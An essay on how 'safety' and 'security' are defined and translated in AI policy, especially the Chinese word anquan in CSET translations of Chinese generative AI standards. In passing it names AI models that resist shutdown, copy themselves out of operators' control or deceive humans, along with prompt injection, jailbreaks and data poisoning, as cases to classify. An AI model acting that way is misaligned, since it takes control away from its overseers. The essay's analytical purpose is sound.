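# Translating "safety" and "security" in AI policy

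## What "safety" and "security" mean in English AI usage

Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) uses both "safety" and "security" to mean protection from harm. In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable harm that a system causes, typically through failure, poor design or foreseeable misuse. Security means protection of systems, people or assets against deliberate attack, theft or abuse. National security means protection of a state and its interests. Other languages divide these meanings differently. Chinese often uses one word, anquan (安全), for both safety and security, as German does with Sicherheit. French has sûreté and sécurité, but which of them corresponds to safety depends on the industry. Japanese and Korean writers choose between native and borrowed terms. Translators of an AI law, a summit declaration or the name of a government institute therefore have to decide which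 meaning the original had, and a wrong choice may change what readers think the text requires.

Even in English, the meanings of "safety" and "security" are unsettled in AI. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the network equipment company, describes "AI security" and "AI safety" as "inconsistently defined" across researchers, policymakers and practitioners, then gives its own definitions, which include fairness and transparency under AI safety. Coldicutt, in *An end to end view of AI safety*, a page for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, calls safety a well-established concept in engineering but a controversial one in AI development. The engineering meanings are more settled, so it makes sense to start with them.

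### The engineering definitions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish Guide 51 for people who draft standards. Its third edition applies to any safety aspect related to people, property or the environment (ISO/IEC, 2014). Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University who proposes a separate Chinese word for security, writes in *此安全非彼安全* that the guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the first edition, ISO/IEC defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Under either definition, a safe machine can still hurt someone, as long as the probability and severity of harm together stay within a level that people accept.

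The guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects*, covers the whole life of a product, including its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) as use that the supplier did not intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". An example would be a driver who dozes off because the lane-keeping works so well. When an AI policy paper lists "misuse" as a risk, the word usually refers to someone deliberately using the system to do harm. A translator who looks up "misuse" in a glossary of standards will find the standards definition and may overlook this deliberate kind.

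The usual reference for security is ISO/IEC 27000, a vocabulary for managing information security. Zhao cites its 2018 edition, which defines information security as the preservation of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that authorised users can reach it when they need it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, apply these ideas to AI. An attacker breaches confidentiality by getting a chatbot to reproduce private records from its training data, and breaches integrity by slipping false examples into that data so that the model later misbehaves. The ISO/IEC definition covers only information, whereas "security" in ordinary English also covers guards, locks,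 borders and armies.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a simple way to distinguish the terms that fits both definitions fairly well. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have spent decades working on systems whose failure can kill, such as aircraft flight control. In that field's classical usage, they write, safety concerns the harm a system might do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment might do to the system. One definition in Electropedia, the IEC's dictionary, makes safety run in the same direction, describing it as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration.

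The shortcut is easy to remember and to apply to a sentence, since one only has to ask who or what gets hurt. Zhao adopts it but warns that it is not a complete definition. Taken literally, it would make a lightning strike on a data centre a security event, which few engineers would accept. It also leaves out motive, which many people would name first if asked how safety and security differ. The definitions in Guide 51 and ISO/IEC 27000, as Zhao reports them, leave out motive too.

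### A line drawn by intent

Motive matters to engineers because it determines which tools work. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line and an attacker, Eve, may change the message in exactly the same way, but they require different protections. To detect noise, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. This doesn't work against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

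The three researchers, all at Ohio State University, base their definitions on that contrast. They define AI safety as a system not causing "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, their surroundings or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, which keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. They divide misuse the same way. A patient relying on wrong medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training data is a safety problem. They class it as a security problem when an attacker uses prompt injection (text that overrides a model's instructions) to make a chatbot write malicious code.

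This gives an immediate answer for a biased diagnostic tool or a hacked car, but not for many of the cases in policy documents.

If a user who wants to hurt someone asks a chatbot for help in plain words and the chatbot helps, nobody has attacked its data, algorithms or operations. Its confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact, so the formal definition of AI security does not cover the case. It is not clearly a safety problem either, because the harm is hardly unintended, at least by the user. Lin and colleagues' examples for chatbots show the difficulty. They list avoiding the "generation of inherently harmful instructions" under safety, and preventing intentional misuse for disinformation or malicious code under security. The definition of safety could specify whose intent counts, but using the developer's intent would make nearly all misuse a safety problem, while using the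 user's would put the same answer from the same model in different categories depending on who asked. Qi and colleagues point to another grey area, in which people feed a chatbot hostile input out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened to Microsoft's Tay.

Bloomfield and Rushby count harm that starts with "rogue users" as a safety concern, along with harm that starts with a fault inside the system, because both affect the world outside. Their shortcut, which goes by the direction of harm, therefore classifies misuse, probably the most common case in AI policy, differently than a distinction based on intent would.

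A model that acts against its own operators complicates the distinction in another way. Lin and colleagues place misaligned goals and power-seeking under safety, and Qi and colleagues do the same with an agent that learns to prevent its operators from shutting it down. Lin and colleagues' definition of security covers human adversaries, namely hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. Yet to the operators, a model that copies itself to an outside server looks much like an insider stealing company property, and some of the countermeasures are the same, such as access controls, isolation and logs. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a European corporation, puts stopping agents from "self-replicating or self-exfiltrating code" under AI security, although the post's own heading for that category is protecting AI from malicious human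 actors. The slip is understandable because the problem has a safety cause and a security remedy, and a classification with only two categories has to ignore one of them.

British policy does not follow Lin and colleagues' division either. In February 2025, a minister warned in a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors. The minister called the AI Security Institute, renamed that month from the AI Safety Institute, critical to dealing with these risks. The institute's current mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", and is not limited to deliberate attacks. A translator who knew only Lin and colleagues' definitions would expect the institute's work to exclude misaligned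 models.

State and political security fall almost entirely outside the scheme. When the institute changed its name, the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, promised protection from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", as GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes him. He was talking about protecting a political order, not the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system. Lin and colleagues do mention disinformation as a security concern, but their definition is about protecting the AI, and a propagandist can use an AI that is working correctly. Kyle meant national security, which English usually marks with the word "national" but sometimes leaves to context. In Chinese official usage, national security includes the security of the political system. English "security" can also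 extend that far, so political security is not necessarily a meaning that a Chinese text adds, though governments may differ in what they count as a threat to their institutions.

### "AI safety" as an umbrella term

Most AI policy in English has used "safety" more broadly than engineers do. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the AI community uses the word as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms, so they have to specify that they use it in the classical sense. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, written for the 2023 summit, acknowledges that AI safety has no universally agreed definition and takes it to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental". The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, likewise includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". Lin and colleagues, who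 quote this phrase, object to the breadth but accept that it can serve general public discussion.

Lin and colleagues trace the wide use of "safety" to the field's early years. People who worried about superintelligent systems in the 2000s wanted to protect humanity from a powerful AI, whatever the route to disaster, and were not mainly interested in the narrower question of defence against human attackers. Qi and colleagues describe three later views of the boundary between safety and security. In 2016, Dario Amodei and co-authors framed AI safety around accidents in machine learning and treated security as a closely related field. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors placed many security problems inside AI safety. Some security specialists regard AI safety as part of AI security.

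The narrow sense of "safety" is still used alongside the broad one. The US National Science Foundation ran a grant programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems which, Qi and colleagues report, expressly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. The 2023 summit's broader sense of "safe" would have included that research.

The table applies three of these definitions to the same cases. Where a source does not discuss a case, the entry follows from that source's definition.

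| Case | Direction of harm (Bloomfield and Rushby) | Intent (Lin and colleagues) | "AI safety" at the 2023 summit (UK government) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice | Safety | Safety | Included |
| A user with bad intent asks plainly, and the model helps | Safety | Unclear: a malicious user, but no attack on the system | Included |
| An attacker uses prompt injection to obtain malicious code | Security, then safety | Security | Included |
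| A thief copies a company's model | Security | Security | Unclear: the AI is the victim, unless the thief then does harm with it |
| A model copies itself out of its operators' control | Safety, if the operators count as its environment | Safety | Included |

Most of the disagreement is in the rows where a person intends harm. The British summit paper includes deliberate harm in "AI safety", so a Chinese or German translator who uses one word for both meanings is arguably more faithful to it than one who picks a technical term for accident prevention. The same choice would be a mistake for the grant programme, which excludes deliberate harm, unless the translator also made that exclusion clear.

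### A car, an update and a safety argument

The two meanings can overlap in practice even when they are defined separately. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which the maker of an automated car writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Its central claim is that the car has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario the engineers identified. Their list contains only accidental hazards: a failed sensor, glare, heavy rain, and an inattentive driver. Each has a countermeasure and test results.

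The car receives software updates over the air. Before installing one, it verifies a digital signature, which does for the update roughly what Alice's secret-key code did for her message. An attacker gets round this check and installs a version that changes one setting in the perception software, for example by raising the confidence level required to treat a detection as a real object. The car may then ignore a dimly lit pedestrian for whom it would previously have braked. The car is now dangerous even though no sensor has failed, the weather is fine, and every hazard on the list still has its mitigation.

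Writers on assurance call such a fact a defeater, meaning that it breaks the argument if true. Zhao argues that this one begins as a security threat and defeats a safety claim. In the general case that Qi and colleagues describe, adversaries compromise some property of the system, the system behaves abnormally, and any resulting harm to people outside it is a safety matter. They add that many breaches hurt nobody.

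An attacker chooses the conditions a system meets, so the engineers cannot simply add the attack to their list as one more rare event. Because accident rates are fairly stable, designers can estimate them from past data and try to minimise the average loss over the conditions the system is likely to meet. But Qi and colleagues observe that a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times may occur every time for someone who can control the conditions that cause it. The designer then has to minimise the largest loss an adversary could cause, which is a different calculation and needs different evidence. Guide 51's combination of probability and severity still applies in principle, but designers cannot estimate the probability from a failure log.

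The example also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that attention tends to shift from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should go the other way. The perception model that the maker tested could have been excellent, but the car on the road was no longer running it as tested.

Zhao argues that wording could affect the review of the safety case. If Chinese review documents call both the accidental hazards and the attack 安全问题, "anquan problems", reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was complete, and never ask for a model of likely attackers, evidence that signature checking works, or controls on the software supply chain. This prediction is plausible, but Zhao does not cite an actual review that went wrong this way. An English-speaking team could make the same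 omission despite having two words.

### Three questions for classifying a passage

Since the English word alone does not reveal the meaning, a reader has to take it from the passage. Qi and colleagues compare safety and security by their threat models, their objectives and their systems of governance, among other things, and their comparison can be turned into questions that a translator can put to a text:

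1. What causes the harm: a fault, a human mistake, an attacker, or the behaviour of the model itself?
2. What does the text aim to protect: people and their surroundings, the AI system and its data, or a state and its institutions?
3. Who must act: product engineers and their regulators, computer security staff, or police and intelligence services?

In the car example, an attacker causes the harm, the people at risk are road users, and the work falls first to whoever runs the update system and its keys, then to the safety engineers who must reopen their argument. Some of these facts concern security and others concern safety, so a translation should keep both meanings. Suppose instead that the manufacturer ships a faulty update with the wrong threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this kind of risk by citing CrowdStrike, the security company whose defective update crashed computers around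 the world in 2024. The pedestrian is in the same danger, but there is no attacker, a valid signature would not help, and the remedy is better testing and a slower rollout. The passage is then about safety throughout, even if the supplier is a security company.

Whether a text is concerned with safety or security can matter even when the harm is slight. In 2024 Qi and colleagues described a dispute over jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its own restrictions. Critics said that a jailbroken model's bomb-making advice was naive and impractical, so there was no real safety hazard. From a security perspective, the same output is evidence of a failure, because the restriction is itself a property worth protecting and someone was able to break it.

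Asking who must act often settles whether a passage is about safety or security when the other questions don't, because institutions divide the work even where definitions don't. In aviation, as Qi and colleagues describe it, safety governance covers standards for aircraft facilities and operating procedures, while security governance covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. The people and budgets differ, and legal responsibility may too. Qi and colleagues cautiously suggest that, under US law, a company that installed no safeguards could be liable for a harmful failure, but a user who defeated good safeguards might break the chain of causation back to the company.

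### Deciding whether a reader was misled

A misreading here is a case where an identifiable reader took a text to mean something its context rules out, because of the word used. A government that understands "AI safety" but dislikes the agenda behind it has not misread the term. Showing that a text could mislead someone does not show that it did. That requires knowing what the text meant in its context, who took it otherwise, and whether the word explains the error better than other causes such as haste, missing background or political interest.

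Cases fall into three grades, depending on how much of this the evidence supports. A case is documented when there is direct evidence for every point, such as a reader's own statement that relies on the wrong sense. It is probable when an identifiable reader went wrong and the word is the best available explanation, but the evidence linking the word to the mistake is indirect. It is possible when the wording would allow the mistake but no one has identified a reader who made it, or when a reader did go wrong but something else explains it equally well.

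Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and take security to be part of it, while policymakers understand the term more narrowly and leave security out. They also imagine a US proposal for an international agreement on "AI safety" that surprises other countries by including security. Both scenarios are coherent, but neither names an actual reader, so both are merely possible. *For Policy's Sake* offers slightly stronger evidence. In the discussion under the post, its author reports repeatedly meeting regulators who put safety and security in the same category and so risk treating adversarial testing purely as a security matter. This first-hand testimony identifies no regulator, document or requirement, so the misunderstanding it describes is also merely possible.

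The medical device industry comes closer. Qi and colleagues recount that the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 so that manufacturers would explicitly consider cybersecurity, although it already had a risk management framework for safety. Congress passed legislation on the same subject in 2022. By their account, risk assessments had previously not covered security. It is harder to tell whether the word "safety" was responsible. Manufacturers may have correctly understood that the rules did not require security, or lacked the expertise, or preferred to save the money. Without a manufacturer on record as having read "safety" to exclude attacks when the rules meant to include them, the case documents a gap in regulation but leaves a misreading only a possibility.

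## Translating the Chinese word anquan in technical standards

Chinese writers usually narrow anquan (安全) by putting another noun in front of it, and many of the resulting compounds have a customary English equivalent. For example, a translator can render shuju anquan as "data security" without having to decide whether the danger is an accident or an attack. Translators have no such convention to follow when anquan appears alone or in "AI anquan", which has the same form as the other compounds but no settled translation.

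| Chinese | Pinyin | Customary English | Complication in AI documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 功能安全 | gongneng anquan | functional safety | Easy to confuse with "functional" data annotation, which trains a model to do its tasks |
| 网络安全 | wangluo anquan | network security, cybersecurity | Can include control of online content |
| 信息安全 | xinxi anquan | information security | Can refer to what the information says |
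| 数据安全 | shuju anquan | data security | Can include bias in training data |
| 国家安全 | guojia anquan | national security | Includes the security of the political system |
| 公共安全 | gonggong anquan | public safety, public security | "Public security" suggests the police |

A Chinese compound containing anquan often covers more than its English equivalent. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) is a partial translation of a paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. CAICT counts bias in training data as a data security risk, alongside tampering and leaks. Its information security risks concern the use of AI to spread information and the content of that information, whereas ISO/IEC defines information security as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. CAICT also lists structural unemployment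 under "societal security". The noun before anquan indicates where a problem arises or who suffers from it, but not whether anyone intended it.

The Chinese for both AI safety and AI security is rengong zhineng anquan (人工智能安全), literally "AI anquan". Anquan can refer to protecting a thing, as in data security, or to protecting people from it, as in food safety (shipin anquan). The phrase may therefore mean protecting AI systems from attackers or protecting people from AI systems. CAICT adds a third sense, the use of AI for security work, and its examples include intrusion detection, censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. DigiChina translates nearly all of this as "security", so the English, like the Chinese, uses the same word for job losses and intrusion detection.

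### Choosing one word, or both

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a series of Chinese AI standards into English. One of its early translations was the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019) by TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. In a note, the translator judged "security" a more appropriate translation of *anquan* than "safety" throughout most of the paper, and used it by default wherever the choice was debatable.

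The note does not explain this judgement, but the paper largely supports it. A working group on data security standards wrote the paper, concentrating on the security of AI itself, and the chapter on risks begins with new kinds of attack. Because the translator used "security" by default, readers cannot tell which uses the translator was sure about. The same chapter covers flaws in algorithms, for example, where "safety" might have been just as good. The translator did not use "security" everywhere, and wrote "personal safety" in a list of risks in the preface.

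CSET chose the opposite default for a national standard on generative AI services. The translation company, Etcetera Language Group, and the editor, Ben Murphy, were the same, so the change was probably not a matter of house style. CSET explains in a footnote that it writes "safety" in most cases because the drafters mainly discuss "the prevention of accidents or unforeseen problems" rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. Choosing the word according to the subject of the text seems right. But such a standard also has clauses about hackers, where the translator has to switch to "security", and English readers may think the Chinese drafters made that distinction.

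By November 2025, CSET had stopped using a default translation of anquan, at least for one document. According to the note in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a translation of a related draft standard, anquan includes protection from both accidental and deliberate harm. It is rendered as "safety", "security", "safety and security" or "safety or security" at the translator's discretion, so each sentence can have the wording that suits it best. But because four English expressions now stand for one Chinese word, someone checking whether two clauses impose the same duty has to go back to the original.

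Other translators keep both words and put a slash between them. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, says in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that it writes "AI safety/security" in cases of ambiguity. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates the title of a CAICT report as *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* in his newsletter, ChinAI. He does not explain the slash there, but he uses a single word where the subject is clearer, writing "AI security risks" when the report cites research on jailbreaks and "safety benchmark" when CAICT tests models for hallucinations.

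The slash in "safety/security" shows that the meaning is in doubt and tells readers who know the convention that the original has a single word. Other readers may assume that the Chinese text names two things. The slash also leaves the decision to the reader, who usually has less context than the translator. In a legal duty it would cause confusion, because a company told to carry out a "safety/security assessment" could reasonably ask whether it needs one assessment or two.

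Even translators who agree to follow the context can disagree about which word fits. CSET's notes treat protection from deliberate harm as security. Concordia AI defines AI safety as protection from the harmful consequences of AI systems, "such as accidents and misuse", and limits AI security to attacks on the systems themselves. TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, published in February 2024, tells providers to watch for anquan risks such as the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. These are security risks by CSET's definitions. Concordia AI would call them safety risks, although it accepts that they can also be security issues. Just before this, the document urges caution about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Those risks are closer to safety by either definition, so a translator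 who used one word for the whole section would get part of it wrong.

### The generative AI service standard

The February 2024 document was the forerunner of a national standard with almost the same name, GB/T 45654-2025. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its Standardization Administration issued the final text in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The drafters titled it in English as SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). CSET published the May 2024 draft in English as SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and kept that wording for the final version, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

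Two companion standards have the same problem. One is officially titled *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (SAMR, 2025), but CSET's translation of the draft has "Safety Specifications". The other is *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (SAMR, 2025), which CSET also calls a safety standard. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, used "security" for all three in its report on a TC260 briefing in April 2024. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) uses "safety" in the headline and "security" in the article. The GB/T number therefore identifies the final text better than any English title.

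The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which, as Geopolitechs explains, companies may choose not to follow. This one probably matters more than "recommended" suggests because, according to its introduction, it supports the official filing process for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. Under its predecessor, providers had to assess themselves against the requirements and submit the report when filing. CSET is unsure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

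The requirements are ordered by the stages of a service. Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must sample the source and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the sampled content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. The provider then filters all the data. Staff annotate examples in two ways. Functional annotation teaches the model to perform tasks, and anquan annotation teaches it to give answers with more anquan. The drafters translate the second term as "security data annotation", which a machine learning engineer might take to mean labelling examples of cyberattacks. CSET's translation, "safety data annotation", is clearer because English-speaking developers normally call this kind of work safety training.

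Once the model is running, the provider has to monitor what users enter, refuse questions that plainly seek forbidden content, and suspend users who keep submitting it. The provider also has conventional computer security duties, such as auditing code for vulnerabilities and separating the training environment from the one that serves users. CSET sensibly uses "security" for these.

### The 31 risks

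An appendix lists the 31 risks that the standard mainly addresses, sorted into five groups. Several other requirements refer to this list.

| Group | Number | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the country's image; inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
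| Discriminatory content | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering physical or mental health; infringing rights to one's likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or personal information; other violations |
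| Failure to meet the needs of demanding services, such as medical information or automatic control | 2 | Content that is seriously inaccurate; content that is not seriously wrong but is no help to the user |

CSET's cover-page summary presents the draft as primarily an effort to stop AI from generating "content the Communist Party finds objectionable". According to its footnote on the title, the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems. Both descriptions can be true from the provider's point of view, because the summary is about what counts as harm and the footnote is about how the harm comes about. A company that runs a chatbot does not want it to call for the overthrow of the socialist system, so an answer that does so is a malfunction, even if the user likes it.

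A reader who knows only the title and the footnote would wrongly expect something like a product safety standard. The accident explanation also fits some clauses poorly. For example, a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter forbidden content is aimed at people who act on purpose.

The standard's test methods show how the drafters ranked the risks. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each risk in the other three. These minimums come to 400 questions on socialist core values, 450 on discrimination, and 280 on the other 14 risks combined. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which has to cover the first two groups but not the others. Only a few of the 31 risks are openly political, but they are in the first group, so the stricter requirements apply to them.

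CSET's summary is still too sweeping. Its examples of objectionable content include copyright infringement and defamation, which are illegal in many countries not ruled by a communist party. CSET's earlier summary of the February 2024 document is more precise. It describes bias, copyright infringement and the disclosure of personal data as widely recognised risks, and describes rules on how a model should discuss China's political system and history as specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

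Probably neither English word fits content control as a whole. "Safety" in the engineering sense suits the inaccurate medical answer and the danger to someone's health. In the broad sense common in AI policy, it could also cover discrimination, which Cisco's framework would class as a safety issue under fairness. "Security" suits trade secrets and personal information, at least when an attacker extracts them. Subversion and separatism belong to national security as Chinese officials use the term, so "safety" makes them sound more technical than they are. "Security" is little better, because next to "cybersecurity" in the full title it suggests protection against hackers. None of the 31 risks is an attack on the model, although an attack could cause several of them.

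The choice between "safety" and "security" also remains unsettled when we look at who must act. The work falls largely to annotators, staff who monitor the service, and people who track changes in national policy. These jobs are closer to content moderation than to safety engineering or computer security. Under the February 2024 document, a provider's cybersecurity chief could sign the self-assessment as the person responsible for it, and a legal officer could sign for the part on legality.

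The compound wangluo anquan, "cybersecurity", can also cover content. According to SAMR, providers must update the keyword list at least once a week, in line with the practical needs of wangluo anquan. The list contains terms connected with subversion, extremism, discrimination and similar content, though a cybersecurity specialist reading this in English might expect malware signatures. TC260 likewise barred providers from training on information that China blocks under its wangluo anquan laws and policies. "Cybersecurity" is the correct translation in both places, but a translator who adds no explanation leaves out what the reader most needs to know, which is that the term covers content here.

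The way providers measure success does favour "safety", because it relies on average rates over a sample, which are better evidence about accidents than about attacks. Providers draw at least 1,000 questions from the test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. They also test at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set has to include questions on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that avoids politics altogether would fail.

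### One word in eight headings

CSET's table of contents for the May 2024 draft switches between "safety" and "security", using one or the other in eight headings. The corresponding Chinese headings in the February 2024 document, which the committee reorganised to produce the draft, all use anquan. The right-hand column shows what happened to each heading in the final standard.

| Heading in CSET's translation of the draft | Word in the February 2024 Chinese heading | Final Chinese heading |
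|---|---|---|
| Training Data Security Requirements | anquan | anquan |
| Data Source Safety | anquan | anquan |
| Data Content Security | anquan | guanli (管理, "management") |
| Data Annotation Safety | anquan | anquan |
| Model Safety Requirements | anquan | anquan |
| Safety Measure Requirements | anquan | anquan |
| Main Safety Risks of Training Data and Generated Content | anquan | anquan |
| Key Safety Assessment Reference Points | anquan | anquan |

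CSET chose "safety" six times and "security" twice. The content does not explain the two exceptions. "Data Content Security" covers filtering out illegal material, respecting copyright and getting consent to use personal information. It does not deal with hackers, and it is no more about deliberate harm than the preceding section, "Data Source Safety". One guess is that the familiar phrase "data security" influenced the translator.

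The body of the translation is inconsistent with its headings. In the overview, CSET refers to "training data content safety" and "model security", but the headings use "security" for training data content and "safety" for models. An English reader might think the drafters wanted one kind of protection for the sources of data and another for its content, and might assign the two sections to different teams. Under the grades set out earlier, this is a possible misreading, because no identifiable reader appears to have made it.

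### Changes in the final standard

Some of the changes between the draft and the final standard are real. The drafters dropped anquan from the heading on data content, as the table shows, and moved the 90 per cent pass rate from an appendix into the main requirements. A new clause requires regular checks for back doors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The draft only mentioned back-door attacks among the malicious inputs to monitor. The appendix on assessment grew from a list of key points into test methods with expected results. The drafters also softened the requirement that annotation rules cover all 31 risks, changing "shall" to "should".

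The drafters also removed the clause on the supply chain for chips, software and computing power. CSET had translated the clause's subject as "supply chain security", but the assessment was mainly about whether supplies would remain continuous and stable. This is another sense of anquan, close to "security" in "energy security", and it need not involve an attack on a computer.

A new section of SAMR's final standard covers models that run on a user's own device. In CSET's translation, it requires an on-device "security module" that carries out "safety reviews" of generated content and keeps "safety logs". All three phrases use *anquan* in the Chinese. "Security module" is a natural technical term and "safety review" is defensible for a check on content, but together they suggest that a security tool has taken on a separate safety task. The module uses keyword lists to check what the model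 writes, so here, too, much of the work is content control.

CSET made the headings more uniform in the final version, using "safety" in every relevant heading in the contents list. It kept "security" further down, for a section on isolating the model's environment to prevent leaks and improper access, where the word fits well. But in one sentence of the introduction, it translated the titles of the two companion standards as "Safety Specifications" and "Security Specifications", although both Chinese titles contain anquan guifan (安全规范) and both official English titles contain "security".

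Some apparent changes between the draft and the final standard exist only in English. CSET's translation of the draft calls for a "security management strategy" when a provider updates or upgrades a model, while the English version of the final standard calls for a "safety management strategy". The Chinese sentence in the final standard is identical to the one in the February 2024 document. The English also changes from "security" to "safety" for the assessments that a provider must repeat after an important update and for problems that it finds through monitoring. Someone comparing the two English versions could wrongly conclude that, in these clauses, Chinese regulators had moved from defending models against attack towards preventing accidents.

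## Reading Chinese policy statements and company pledges on AI

A technical standard usually has enough detail to show what kind of harm its drafters meant, as the 31 risks in the generative AI service standard do. A political document may mention AI anquan in only one clause, without defining it. The translator then has to consider where the clause appears, who issued the document, and what officials and experts later wrote about it. These kinds of evidence differ in strength and sometimes conflict.

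### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party held the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Their decision contains one clause on AI anquan. The party's official English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, suggests a more literal translation: "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

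Both versions use "safety" and differ mainly in how they describe what the state will do. "Oversight systems" could mean little more than a committee and some reporting duties, while "supervision and regulation" suggests an agency with legal powers. The official version also includes a purpose, "to ensure", that the literal one lacks. Neither version helps much in deciding whether anquan means "safety" or "security" here, because "an AI security supervision and regulation system" would be an equally literal translation.

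Sheehan therefore looks at the surrounding text. The clause falls in a large section on national security risks, in a subsection on "public security governance". That subsection also covers disaster prevention and relief, food and drug safety, and early warning for "biosafety and biosecurity", and a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system comes immediately before the AI clause. Sheehan concludes that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial disasters or epidemics. He is confident that it did not mean the content chatbots produce, because the decision covers that briefly in a separate section.

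The clause's position is good evidence of the scale of the harm but weaker evidence of its cause. Floods and contaminated medicine are mostly safety matters, while cybersecurity is mostly about attackers. For biology, the official translators used two English words for what is ordinarily one Chinese compound, shengwu anquan (生物安全), presumably to cover both laboratory accidents and deliberate releases. They could have done the same for AI, and "safety and security" would arguably have suited the subsection better than "safety" alone. Sheehan's exclusion of chatbot content is reasonable, but it is uncertain because Chinese regulators sometimes treat content control as part of cybersecurity.

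Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) records two similar groupings from February 2025. The Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, held a study session on building "a safer China" and classed AI risks under public security, along with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. That same week, the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI, animal epidemics, and financial anomalies as risks to monitor. The 2024 grouping of AI with disasters was therefore probably deliberate, although the later drafters may simply have copied it.

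The commentary on the clause is harder to interpret. According to Sheehan, the official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", which are unlike floods or epidemics. An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, then called for research into "frontier safety technology" and the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", which is close to what Western researchers mean by AI safety.

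The explainer should count for more than the op-ed, because it accompanied the decision. A senior official in Jiangsu Province wrote the op-ed, as *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out. The op-ed shows that an official could publish this interpretation in the party's main newspaper, but not that the leadership had this interpretation in mind when approving the clause. Sheehan leaves open which risks the party meant.

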